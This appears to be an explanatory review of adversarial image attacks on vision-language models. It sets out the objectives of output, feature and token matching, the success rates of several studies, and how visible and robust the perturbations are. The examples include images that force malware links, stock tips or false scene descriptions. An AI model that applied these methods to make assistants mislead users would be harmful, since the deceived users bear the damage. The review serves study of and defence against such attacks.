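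In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) took images computed for one prompt and tested them on other prompts, using OpenFlamingo, short targets and a generous perturbation budget of 16/255. The images produced the exact target on only 17% to 37% of the other prompts, depending on the target.

Luo and colleagues concluded that neither length nor word frequency explained the differences between targets. "Metaphor" reached 37%, although it is a strange thing to say about a photograph, while the much more natural "not sure" reached 17%. The three-word "I am sorry" reached 36%, compared with 22% for the single word "unknown". These results suggest that word count alone does not determine how hard a sentence is to force. However, the experiment covered only targets of one to three words and measured whether an attack survived a new prompt, so it provides little evidence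 about how hard an eight-word sentence is to force in the first place.

Adding up the loss over ten prompts raised the success rates for the same targets to between 31% and 75%. Luo and colleagues raised them further, to between 55% and 87%, by also altering the prompts during the optimisation. At intervals, their method shifts the numbers that represent a prompt in the direction that makes the target less likely, so the image must be optimised to produce the target despite the shift. The user's prompt stays unaltered when the finished image is used.

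### One picture, a thousand instructions

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, applied the same remedy on a much larger scale. They wanted LLaVA to answer every request with "Download the guide at malware.com for an interactive tour!" Their method, Behaviour Matching, sums the output-matching loss over many prompts, in this case the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset. They attacked a version of LLaVA that uses a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model.

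The researchers optimised each image for up to 12 hours on a data-centre graphics card, then rounded its colour values to whole numbers, as an ordinary image file requires. They tested each image on 1,000 instructions they had not used in the optimisation. To count as a success, the whole answer had to match the target exactly, apart from spaces at either end.

| Budget ε | Exact answers |
|---|---|
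| 1/255 | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% |
| 8/255 | 99% |
| 16/255 | 99% |
| 32/255 | 100% |

The failure at 1/255 is compatible with the 51.66% that Schlarmann and Hein reported at the same budget, because their task was different. They computed a separate change for each photograph and needed it to work with one prompt, whereas Bailey and colleagues needed one altered picture to override a thousand unfamiliar requests with a longer sentence. Schlarmann and Hein also attacked a different model, OpenFlamingo, and measured success as a share of photographs, while Bailey and colleagues attacked LLaVA and measured it as a share of instructions. Bailey and colleagues tested other starting pictures in a related attack, which makes the model repeat the user's request between four random dictionary words. Five random photographs averaged 90% success, but at the much larger budget of 32/255.

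Text attacks were less effective than the image attack. The best one at the time, which adds a string of optimised nonsense tokens to the user's request, produced the exact sentence in only 13.5% of cases. However, the image attack worked only on the models used to optimise the image. Images optimised on LLaVA never produced the sentence on BLIP-2, and images optimised on BLIP-2 failed on LLaVA. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded in 99.8% and 80.6% of cases on those models, respectively, but scored 0% on BLIP-2.

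Making a model repeat a sentence is also much easier than giving it a consistent false belief. In another experiment, Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA answer all questions as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. They recorded the model's token probabilities with that claim written into the prompt, then optimised a picture to reproduce those probabilities when the prompt left the claim out. They checked the answers to 20 questions by hand, including one about which river runs beside the tower. With changes to the picture limited to 4/255, the success rate was 0%, compared with 94% for the fixed sentence at the same limit. It rose to 5% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255, and reached 85% only with no limit.

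A model that gives the same reply to everything will soon look broken to its user. But an image computed for a single prompt may fail on others, and the attacker cannot know what the user will ask. Schlarmann and Hein (2026) confirmed this on Qwen3-VL, using a target sentence that recommends buying GameStop shares. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, their single-prompt attack from 2023 failed almost completely after the first exchange of a conversation. The target sentence often appeared in unrelated answers, and longer conversations weakened the attack.

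Their new version adds a second term to the objective. The attacker maximises

log p(normal answer | first question, x′) + log p(target | conversation so far, trigger question, x′)

The first term keeps the model's opening answer correct, for example when the user asks where a landmark is. The second makes the target likely when the user later asks which stock to buy. The image can affect later answers because it stays in the model's input for the whole conversation. During the 2,000 optimisation steps, the attacker varies the conversation's length, up to eight exchanges, so that the image doesn't depend on one particular history.

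Schlarmann and Hein tested conversations of up to 27 exchanges on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, with 20 images for each target. The attack worked on some images for every model and every target, including a recommendation for an Apple car that does not exist, and the models often made up reasons to support the advice. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than Qwen2.5-VL. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained a keyword such as "GameStop" without naming a rival and the keyword had not appeared earlier in the conversation, so the model did not have to produce an exact sentence. Moderate success rates are enough for an attacker, who can test each picture in advance and post only the ones that work.

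## How can an image make a model describe a different scene?

An attacker can make a model describe the wrong scene by altering a picture until the vision encoder gives it nearly the same features as a picture of something else. The language model works only from those features, so it fluently describes the other scene. This method is called feature matching, and it doesn't require the attacker to choose the model's words. Chaturvedi and Garain used it on captioning systems in 2019, starting from blank images, and Aafaq and colleagues used it on ordinary photographs in 2021.

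### Measuring how close two pictures are

The attacker needs a number for how similar two lists of features are. The usual choice is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the lists and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If *f* is the encoder, *x* the source picture and *z* the target picture, the attacker looks for the altered picture *x′* that maximises

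cos( f(x′), f(z) ), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*

PGD solves this as it does for output matching, except that the backward pass runs through the encoder alone.

Suppose an encoder gave each picture only two numbers, the first high for birds and the second high for buses. The source is a photograph of a bird with features (4, 1), and the target is a photograph of a bus with features (1, 4). All the numbers here are invented:

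| Picture | Features | Cosine similarity to target | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (4, 1) | 0.47 | 9.0 |
| Partway through | (3, 3) | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| At the end | (1.5, 5) | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| Same direction as target, twice as long | (2, 8) | 1.00 | 8.5 |

At the end, a language model that reads these features would describe a bus, although the picture still shows a bird. The choice of measure matters in the last row, where (2, 8) matches the target perfectly by cosine similarity. Some attacks instead use mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two lists. By that measure, (2, 8) is almost as far from the target as the source was.

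A real encoder outputs hundreds of numbers for a whole picture, and none of them stands for anything as tidy as "bus".

### Three ways to aim

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried feature matching on models they treated as black boxes. They computed the images using public encoders such as CLIP and gave them to the victim models. The attacker could not change the user's question.

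The simplest variant matches the image's features to those of the target text. CLIP's text and image features are comparable, so the attacker can use the features of the sentence "a small bus on a street" as the target without needing a picture of a bus.

In the next variant, the attacker gives the target sentence to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion and matches the features of the resulting picture. Zhao and colleagues preferred this because earlier research had found that models like CLIP largely ignore word order. Such a model may barely distinguish a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog, so the sentence's features don't reliably represent the scene.

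Measurements on the surrogate support this. With one version of CLIP, unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to randomly chosen target sentences, and generated pictures of the targets reached 0.313. Picture matching raised the altered photographs to 0.302, about as high as the generated pictures, while text matching raised them to 0.570. The higher score is probably not an advantage, because an image that CLIP rates as a better match than any normal picture is likely to rely on quirks of CLIP that other encoders lack. Zhao and colleagues also suspected overfitting when text matching transferred worse.

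The last variant refines the picture by asking the victim model about it. Let S(x′) be the similarity between the model's answer and the target sentence, as a CLIP text encoder measures it. The attacker cannot compute the gradient of S without the victim's weights, but can estimate it by adding random noise to the picture and watching how the answers change:

∇S(x′) ≈ (1 / Nσ) · Σₙ [ S(x′ + σδₙ) − S(x′) ] · δₙ

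Each δₙ is a random pattern of noise, σ is its strength and *N* is the number of patterns. The attacker adds to the picture some of each pattern that moves the answer closer to the target, and subtracts some of each pattern that moves it away. Zhao and colleagues used 100 patterns per step and eight steps, or roughly 800 questions for each picture. They started from the result of picture matching, since random noise on an unaltered photograph would rarely push the answer towards the target.

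### The 2023 results

The source pictures were photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers. For each one, the researchers drew a random caption from COCO as the target, so source and target usually had nothing in common. The budget was 8/255, with 100 steps of PGD for text and picture matching. They asked every model that takes a question "what is the content of this image?" and compared its answer with the target caption, using five CLIP text encoders. The averages were:

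| Victim model | Unaltered | Text matching | Picture matching | Picture matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

(The text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 agree to three decimals on all five encoders, so one row may be a duplicate of the other.)

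These scores measure similarity between captions, so a score of 0.543 does not mean that the attack worked 54.3% of the time. Even two unrelated captions score between about 0.4 and 0.5, because both are short English descriptions of pictures. In an example from *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2025), an unrelated caption scored 0.519 against a target about a man and a boy playing baseball, while "Two young boys playing baseball on a field" scored 0.936.

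An average also doesn't show how many individual attacks succeeded. If failed attacks score 0.45 and successful ones 0.90, BLIP-2's average of 0.543 would mean that about one attack in five succeeded. But the average would be the same if every caption had moved slightly towards its target and none had reached it.

Picture matching raised LLaVA's score by only 0.012. Queries then raised it to 0.542, but the score may have risen more than the quality of the deception, because the query method optimises the similarity of two texts under a CLIP encoder and the evaluation measures almost the same thing. Queries are also slow and easy to count. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, say that query-based methods are often impractical against large models because of delays and the price of access.

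The published examples show that the attack could work well on individual pictures. When the target was "A photo of a mushroom growing from the earth", BLIP-2 described an altered picture of a girl playing with bubbles as "A stuffed white mushroom sitting next to leaves". The pixel changes contained no faint mushroom or other trace of a target. When the researchers magnified some of these changes and had UniDiffuser caption them alone, the captions were unrelated to the target text.

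Adding random noise to a finished image weakened the attack in stages. Before any noise was added, the model captioned one altered painting of sunflowers "A red and black bird sitting on top of a tree branch". With some noise, it described the bird as sitting on a sunflower, and with more noise it described only sunflowers. Features partway between two scenes can evidently produce a description that blends them.

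### Was LLaVA resistant?

Later studies reran picture matching on LLaVA at the same budget of 8/255 and got much stronger results. They also measured success directly, using a method from Xie and colleagues in which GPT-4 compares the model's answer with the original description and the target. The answer scores 0 if it still fits the original, 0.5 if it fits neither, and 1 if its main objects match the target. Only a 1 counts as a targeted success. When the target was a horse-drawn trolley full of people and the model described a small bus, GPT-4 gave the answer 0.5.

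Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, computed the images on the same pretrained encoder that the victim model used. LLaVA's similarity score rose from 0.447 to 0.689, and 47.3% of the attacks succeeded. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, the score rose from 0.359 to 0.585, and 61.0% succeeded. The lower score came with the higher success rate, which is another reason not to treat the similarity score as a success rate. In the same rerun, picture matching succeeded 82.8% of the time on BLIP-2.

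The small change in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how well LLaVA resists attack. The most likely explanation is a poor match between surrogate and victim, but the studies also differed in other ways, as their different scores for unaltered pictures show. Cao and colleagues call their attack black-box because it does not use the victim's language model or connecting layer, but the attacker must still know which encoder the victim uses and be able to download it. That is possible with LLaVA but not with most commercial assistants, and Wang and colleagues' plain picture matching produced no targeted successes on three of those.

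Another weakness of the 2023 method is that it matches one summary list for the whole picture. LLaVA's language model works from a separate list for each patch, and an attack can bring the summary close to the target while leaving much of the patch information in place. Wang and colleagues therefore also matched features at several inner layers of the encoder, both the summary and the average over all patches. They replaced the single target picture with a weighted mixture of five generated ones, so that the image would not depend on the details of any one. The effect on LLaVA was large:

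| What the attack matches | Targeted success on LLaVA |
|---|---|
| Target text only | 27.6% |
| Text and five target pictures | 66.1% |
| Text and inner-layer features | 92.9% |
| All of these, plus text features at inner layers | 96.4% |

LLaVA-NeXT, a larger successor with 72 billion parameters, was harder to fool. Plain picture matching succeeded on 15.6% of pictures and the full method on 73.4%. A later method extends this approach by matching features token by token.

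### Breaking the weakest link

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), Zini, Addad and Kapusta assume that the attacker has the victim model's own encoder. They present optimising through the encoder alone as the main novelty of their attack, but Zhao and colleagues had already done this in 2023. The 2026 paper is more useful for its tests on newer models and its measurements of the resources the attack needs.

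The method alters a source photograph over 50 steps to minimise the mean squared error between its features and those of a target photograph. In the paper's best example, Granite-Vision describes an altered photograph of a military tank as an ambulance. Each pixel value in that photograph could change by at most 0.05 of the full brightness range, or about 13/255.

For the main test, Zini and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. They had each model describe the altered picture in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether the description meant the same as the one for the target. The targeted success rates, averaged over four runs, were:

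| Budget | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (about 13/255) | 41.2% | 26.4% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 (about 26/255) | 47.1% | 27.7% | 20.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 (51/255) | 45.9% | 29.5% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

Even the smallest of these budgets exceeds the 8/255 used in the other studies, and the largest lets every colour value change by a fifth of the full range. It is hard to accept that the changes in the bottom row are imperceptible, as Zini and colleagues call them. The tank is a single success on the most vulnerable of the four models, so it shows that the attack can work but not that it usually does.

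Quadrupling the budget made surprisingly little difference on Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi, so something else was probably limiting the attack. It may have needed more than 50 steps, or it may have needed to match more than one set of features. Zini and colleagues had to adapt the method to each model because the encoders expose different layers. Phi's rate of about 2% could therefore mean that Phi is robust, as they suggest, or that the attack optimised features that matter less to its language model.

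When any wrong description counted as success, the attack worked at least 93% of the time on all four models, including Phi, even at the smallest budget. As with output matching, making a model give a chosen answer is much harder than making it give just any wrong answer.

### Compared with output matching

Feature matching takes less computation because the encoder is a small part of the model, holding between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models that Zini and colleagues tested. On Qwen2.5-VL, their attack took about 100 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card, whereas optimising through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Schlarmann and Hein succeeded with whole-model optimisation on other models, so this result compares speed on one model and does not prove that output matching fails. The attack is faster with smaller encoders. Wang and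 colleagues needed under three seconds per picture for plain picture matching and 6.6 seconds for their full method.

Feature matching also depends less on the user's question. Images made by output matching often fail on new prompts, but the loss in feature matching contains no prompt. Once the image's features resemble those of another scene, they can mislead the model whatever the user asks about the picture. Zhao and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 an altered picture of a monkey holding a lightsaber, with an astronaut riding a horse as the target. The model described the astronaut and added a comet and a glowing ring of light that the target text did not mention. When asked how the picture would make people feel, it answered that an astronaut on a horse might inspire them to reach for the stars. This single conversation doesn't show how often the attack works, but follow-up questions would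 not have exposed the falsehood. Bailey and colleagues had much more trouble getting LLaVA to answer consistently as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

In return, the attacker gives up control over wording. When the target was "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", BLIP-2 described the image as a pencil drawing of a sports car. That would satisfy an attacker who wants the model to report a car, but not one who needs it to name the brand. The target also has to be something a picture can show. A bus is easy to show, but a claim that a vaccine caused someone's illness has no obvious picture, so output matching suits that claim better.

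Plain feature matching is also coarse, because it replaces the whole scene. An attacker may want to change the colour of one coat and leave the street around it alone, so that the rest of the answer agrees with what the user sees. Cao and colleagues tried this using the Q-former, the module that condenses a picture into 32 lists of numbers in models like BLIP-2. Their attack leaves the three lists most related to the false answer free to change and penalises changes to the other 29:

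loss = attack loss + λ · Σ ‖qᵢ(x′) − qᵢ(x)‖², summed over the 29 other lists

Here qᵢ is one of the lists and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack loss combines feature matching with a term that raises the probability of the false answer under the Q-former's own text module, so the method also partly relies on output matching.

The test used 1,065 pictures, each with one question to be answered falsely and one about an unrelated part of the scene. Every model had answered both correctly before the attack. On BLIP-2, plain picture matching produced the chosen false answer 64.0% of the time and left 72.5% of the unrelated answers correct. The new method raised these figures to 83.3% and 85.2%. On LLaVA, which has no Q-former, it raised the rate of chosen false answers from 46.1% to 65.5% and the share of unrelated answers left correct from 71.0% to 76.7%. LLaVA therefore still got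 nearly a quarter of the unrelated questions wrong, which might alert a user who asked one of them.

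## How small can the change be, and what counts as success?

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as a success. Some of the studies described so far required an exact sentence, while others accepted a keyword, a high similarity score or a favourable rating from another language model. Their success rates are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies allow the same amount of change to the image.

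### One answer under several criteria

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of passengers boarding a red bus so that a model will describe it as "A red fire engine stands outside a school". The model instead outputs "A red fire truck stands in the street while passengers wait to board." In separate conversations about the same picture, it labels the main object a fire truck and answers yes both when asked whether the picture shows a fire engine and when asked whether it shows a bus. This example and the similarity score below are invented.

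| Criterion | Condition for success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | The answer differs from the one for the unaltered picture | Success |
| Exact string | The answer matches the target sentence word for word | Failure |
| Keywords | The answer contains "red", "fire" and "school" | Two of three, so success only if half are enough |
| Similarity score | A text encoder rates the answer and the target as alike | 0.80, with no obvious pass mark |
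| Judge model | Another language model decides that the main object matches | Success |
| Several questions | The model names the target, confirms it and denies the source | Failure, because it still reports a bus |

An exact match is easy to check and suits a web address or a slogan, but it excludes "fire truck", which would mislead a user as much as "fire engine". Keyword matching allows for rewording, but it would also accept "There is no fire engine here". A judge model can handle both cases, though its verdict depends on its instructions. For example, a judge that compares whole descriptions might reject the answer above because it doesn't mention the school.

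Asking the model several questions shows whether its answers still reflect the source image. This test can be too strict, since a user who asks only for a description would hear about a fire truck and never learn that the model also reports a bus in answer to other questions.

### Matching every token at its position

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used a strict test of this last kind to find out how small a change can replace a picture's content. They suspected that models had seemed robust at 4/255 and below because the available attacks were weak.

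Their attack is a form of feature matching. Earlier versions mostly compared one summary of the whole picture, or an average over its patches. This one compares each visual token of the altered picture with the token at the same position in the target picture, which the researchers first resize to the source's dimensions. Qwen3-VL's language model receives four sets of visual tokens, one at its input and three in its early layers. The attack maximises the average similarity over all of them:

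(1/4) Σₛ (1/N) Σᵢ cos( fₛ,ᵢ(x′), fₛ,ᵢ(z) ), with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value *j*

Here fₛ,ᵢ is token *i* in set *s*, *N* is the number of tokens in each set, *x′* is the altered picture and *z* is the target. As the token covering a dog's head moves towards the corresponding token in a picture of a cat, it carries less information about the dog, so the attack inserts the target and removes the source at the same time.

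The researchers drew 469 pairs of photographs from COCO, covering 102 categories of main subject. Some pairs were closely related and others had little in common. They optimised each picture for 500 steps with full access to the model, then put four requests to it, each in a new conversation:

- Name the main object.
- Describe the image in one short sentence.
- Is there a [target] in this image?
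- Is there a [source] in this image?

Strict success requires the model to name the target, answer yes about the target and no about the source, and give four linguistically valid answers. The content of the description does not count, because descriptions can vary in what they present as the main object. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers and could accept a synonym for the target but not a broader term, such as "animal" for "cat".

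| Budget | Qwen3-VL, strict success | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, strict success | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At 16/255, strict success on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. At 1/255, the attack almost never replaced a still image completely. The two models gave similar results despite having different encoders, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one encoder. But both come from the same developer, and on LLaVA-1.5 the attack did not converge within 500 steps, so the researchers reported no success rate.

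The "target confirmed" columns probably overstate the attack's success a little. Zhang and colleagues also tested a targeted version of PA-Attack, an existing attack on vision encoders. Under it, Qwen3-VL named the target as the main object less than 1% of the time but still answered yes about the target for 8% to 12% of the pictures. Some of the yes answers in the table may also reflect a tendency to say yes, or a resemblance between the two subjects.

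### Why output matching stopped at 24%

Zhang and colleagues also ran output matching on the same pairs, optimising each picture until Qwen3-VL would answer "What is the main object in this image?" with the target's one-word label. Strict success stayed near 24% as the limit on pixel changes rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Output matching did better than token matching only at naming the main object, the task it was optimised for, and it did poorly at making the model deny the source.

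The researchers attribute this to the loss, which rewards the target label but does nothing to remove the source. PA-Attack had the opposite problem, which suggests that erasing the source and inserting the target are separate tasks. As its budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of Qwen3-VL's answers that denied the source rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the answers still almost never named the target. Its strict success rate was zero at every budget.

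The way they ran output matching probably also contributed to the plateau. They stopped the optimisation as soon as the target label became the model's top choice, because continuing made the answers less fluent, and an attack that stops there gains little from a larger budget. They also optimised for only one question. An attacker who added "no" as the target answer to "Is there a dog in this image?" might do better, so 24% is not necessarily the limit of output matching.

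Token matching can also exceed 38.2%. When the researchers aligned only the three sets of tokens that enter the early layers, strict success at 4/255 rose to 50.1%. Aligning only the set at the input gave 12.6%. All these rates depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts, which the researchers did not check against human judgments.

### Partly replaced scenes

Many attacks that failed the strict test still had an effect. At 4/255, 42.4% of token-matching attempts and 44.3% of output-matching attempts ended in partial replacement, in which Qwen3-VL confirmed the target but named something else as the main object or still reported the source. With larger budgets, token matching turned many of these cases into complete replacements, while output matching mostly did not.

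The model often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. In one example, the source image showed a dog on sunlit stone steps and the target image showed a tabby cat. Qwen3-VL described the cat lying on the steps. That attack passed the strict test, so an attack can count as a complete replacement even when the model's description keeps the original background.

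Merged descriptions may be more dangerous than clean replacements. When an answer mentions the stone steps that a user can see in the image, the user has some reason to trust the rest of it. The strict rate leaves out these answers, although they could mislead people, and the researchers argue that any simple count of successes and failures hides such cases.

### Video

The attack needed an even smaller budget on video. Zhang and colleagues used 128 pairs of five-second clips, each pair consisting of a source and a target, and altered the frames that Qwen3-VL samples from the source. At a budget of 1/255, strict success was 35.9%, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3% of cases. At 2/255, strict success rose to 63.3%, compared with 6.3% for output matching.

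It is unclear why video is easier to attack. Having more visual tokens does not seem to be the reason, since at 2/255 the attack succeeded 57.8% of the time with four sampled frames and 60.9% with twenty. The clips and photographs came from different collections, which may account for some of the gap.

Fusion occurred here too. With a film scene as the source and potato peeling as the target, Qwen3-VL described a person peeling something with a knife, but kept the woman, outdoor setting and watermark from the film. It identified the main object as a banana, which appeared in neither clip.

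These results come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers stored the altered frames losslessly and assumed that the model would sample exactly those frames. A system with a different sampling rate would also pick up unaltered frames. The researchers did not test whether the effect survives re-encoding, which video-sharing sites routinely apply to uploads.

### Captions and answers to questions

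Success also varies with what the user asks. Luo and colleagues tried to make models answer "unknown" to many prompts about the same altered picture, at a budget of 16/255, and counted only exact matches as successes. The ten-prompt rows below use their full method, which also alters the prompts during optimisation.

| Model and prompts used in optimisation | General questions | Questions about the particular picture | Classification | Captioning |
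|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, one prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% |
| OpenFlamingo, ten prompts | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% |
| BLIP-2, one prompt | 24% | 34% | 45% | 32% |
| BLIP-2, ten prompts | 86% | 90% | 82% | 84% |

With ten prompts, the success rate on OpenFlamingo was about 60 percentage points lower for captioning than for question answering. On BLIP-2 the gap was only two to six points, so captions are not always harder to control. Success also depended on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the method still succeeded on 75% of picture-specific questions to OpenFlamingo but on only 3% of captioning prompts.

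The exact-match criterion may explain part of OpenFlamingo's gap. "Unknown" is a complete answer to a question, but a caption is more likely to be a full sentence. If the model wrote "unknown man on a bench", the attack would count as a failure even though the target word appeared. This cannot be the whole explanation, because success on captioning prompts varied widely even among short target phrases, from 72% for "I am sorry" and 70% for "I need a new phone" to 4% for "I do not know". The captioning success rate for one target is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

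### Disrupting an answer and inserting a chosen one

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately whether an answer changed and whether it contained the attacker's content. They chose seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "the election was rigged and stolen". For each phrase, they optimised abstract pictures on groups of two to four open models, using 60 questions. A pretrained generator, AnyAttack, then converted each abstract picture into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which they added to seven ordinary pictures.

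The same small models then answered 15 questions about each altered picture and its original. This produced 6,615 pairs of answers, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording changed, by an automatic text comparison | 66.4% |
| Substantial or complete change, by the judge model | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the target | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Target phrase, verbatim or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

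The attack would look highly effective if a researcher counted every changed answer as a success, but almost useless if the answer had to contain the target phrase.

The insertions that did occur often matched the target only roughly. When asked to extract the text from a screenshot of Python code, Qwen2.5-VL described browser tabs and wrote out the address www.example.com. For the target "tell me your card number", DeepSeek-VL described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. Liu and Lao think insertion works best on documents, where such details are expected. Their counts support this only weakly. The bill produced 13 insertions and the code screenshot 11, but a photograph of a dog produced eight and a chat screenshot none.

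A third of the pairs came from BLIP-2, whose answers never changed. Liu and Lao suggest that its Q-former may filter out the perturbation, but they note in their appendix that BLIP-2 merely repeated the question for altered and unaltered pictures alike. Its answers therefore cannot be used to judge whether an attack worked. Without BLIP-2, more than 99% of the answers changed in wording and about 70% changed substantially, but only 1.1% contained anything related to the target.

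These low insertion rates reflect the indirect method more than the difficulty of inserting a phrase. Liu and Lao suspect that AnyAttack's generator loses the specific wording when it converts the abstract picture. Bailey and colleagues, who optimised the picture directly, made LLaVA give a fixed sentence 94% of the time at a quarter of this budget. For the disruption figures, Liu and Lao compared the altered pictures only with clean ones, so random noise of the same strength might have caused some of the rewording. They also say they checked their judge against a human labeller, but the labels came from another model, Claude Opus 4.7.

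### How visible are the changes?

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible judging only by its budget. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, for example, ran no tests with human viewers.

Some studies add a measure of distortion. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is computed from *r*, the root-mean-square change in steps on the 0-to-255 scale:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

A higher PSNR means less distortion. If every colour value changes by the full budget, PSNR is 48.1 decibels at 1/255, 36.1 at 4/255, 30.1 at 8/255 and 24.0 at 16/255. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of two pictures, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical.

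*Seeing No Evil* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, reports a PSNR of 28.2 decibels and an SSIM of 0.990 at 16/255, and calls the altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals. Liu and Lao's pictures had a PSNR of 25.2 decibels at the same budget. These PSNRs correspond to typical changes of 9.9 and 14.0 steps, so two attacks with the same budget can differ by about 40% in how much they alter a picture. SSIM is also hard to interpret, because there is no fixed value at which people begin to notice a change. In *Seeing No Evil*, doubling the budget to 32/255 lowered SSIM only to 0.963.

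In tests, people still noticed many of the altered images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that viewers spotted 42% of altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The rate varied widely by attack method, from about 30% for M-Attack to 54% for SSA-CWA and 84% for AnyAttack. The paper's introduction nonetheless describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to humans.

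*VEAttack* (2025) shows what viewers may be noticing. In one of its comparisons, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack left recognisable outlines of fruit from the target picture on a green leaf, and M-Attack left obvious texture distortions. The paper presents its own perturbations as much harder to see, but its attack has an easier task because it is untargeted and uses the victim's own encoder. The other three methods aim for a chosen target on models the attacker cannot inspect, which usually takes a stronger perturbation.

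A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because people who expect altered pictures may also suspect clean ones. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey designed to measure both. Each participant judged 50 images, which were ten photographs of birds shown unaltered and with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. To explain the task, the researchers used 8/255 as their example of a highly perturbed image, although other papers claim that perturbations twice as large are invisible.

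Participants in such tests know what to look for, but an ordinary user does not and has no original for comparison. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note that people might dismiss a perturbation as a harmless imaging artefact, so a visible change may still go unquestioned. They also found that subtle adversarial changes can influence human perception, so a change that nobody notices may still affect the viewer.

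### Compression and resizing

Most pictures change between the attacker's computer and the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Either can damage a perturbation computed pixel by pixel. In *Seeing No Evil*, JPEG compression or resizing by a factor of 0.9 removed most of the attack's effect on Qwen-VL.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar avoided both problems by saving their images as PNG files, which lose no detail, at a resolution that Qwen3-VL accepts without further resizing.

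Some attacks still work after the image is transformed. When Luo and colleagues randomly rotated their altered pictures before showing them to OpenFlamingo, overall success fell only from 74% to 70%, even though they had not designed the pictures to withstand rotation. However, they used a budget of 16/255, and rotation does not discard fine detail the way JPEG compression does.

### The rates side by side

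In every row below, the attacker had the weights of the victim model or at least of its encoder. The success rates are based on different criteria, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Study | Model | Budget | Criterion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | OpenFlamingo | 1/255 | Exact target sentence appears in the output | 4.0% or 51.7%, depending on the sentence |
| Schlarmann and Hein | OpenFlamingo | 4/255 | Exact target sentence appears in the output | 83.8% or 100%, depending on the sentence |
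| Bailey and colleagues | LLaVA | 4/255 | Whole answer matches, on new instructions | 94% |
| Luo and colleagues | OpenFlamingo | 16/255 | Whole answer matches, on picture-specific questions | 98% |
| Luo and colleagues | OpenFlamingo | 16/255 | Whole answer matches, on captioning prompts | 34% |
| Luo and colleagues | BLIP-2 | 16/255 | Whole answer matches, on captioning prompts | 84% |
| Zini and colleagues | Granite-Vision | about 13/255 | Judge model finds that the description fits the target | 41.2% |
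| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 2/255 | Names the target, confirms it and denies the source | 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 4/255 | Names the target, confirms it and denies the source | 38.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 16/255 | Names the target, confirms it and denies the source | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | 4/255 | Names the target, confirms it and denies the source | 33.0% |
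| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, video | 1/255 | Names the target, confirms it and denies the source | 35.9% |
| Liu and Lao | Four small models | 16/255 | Wording of the answer changes | 66.4% |
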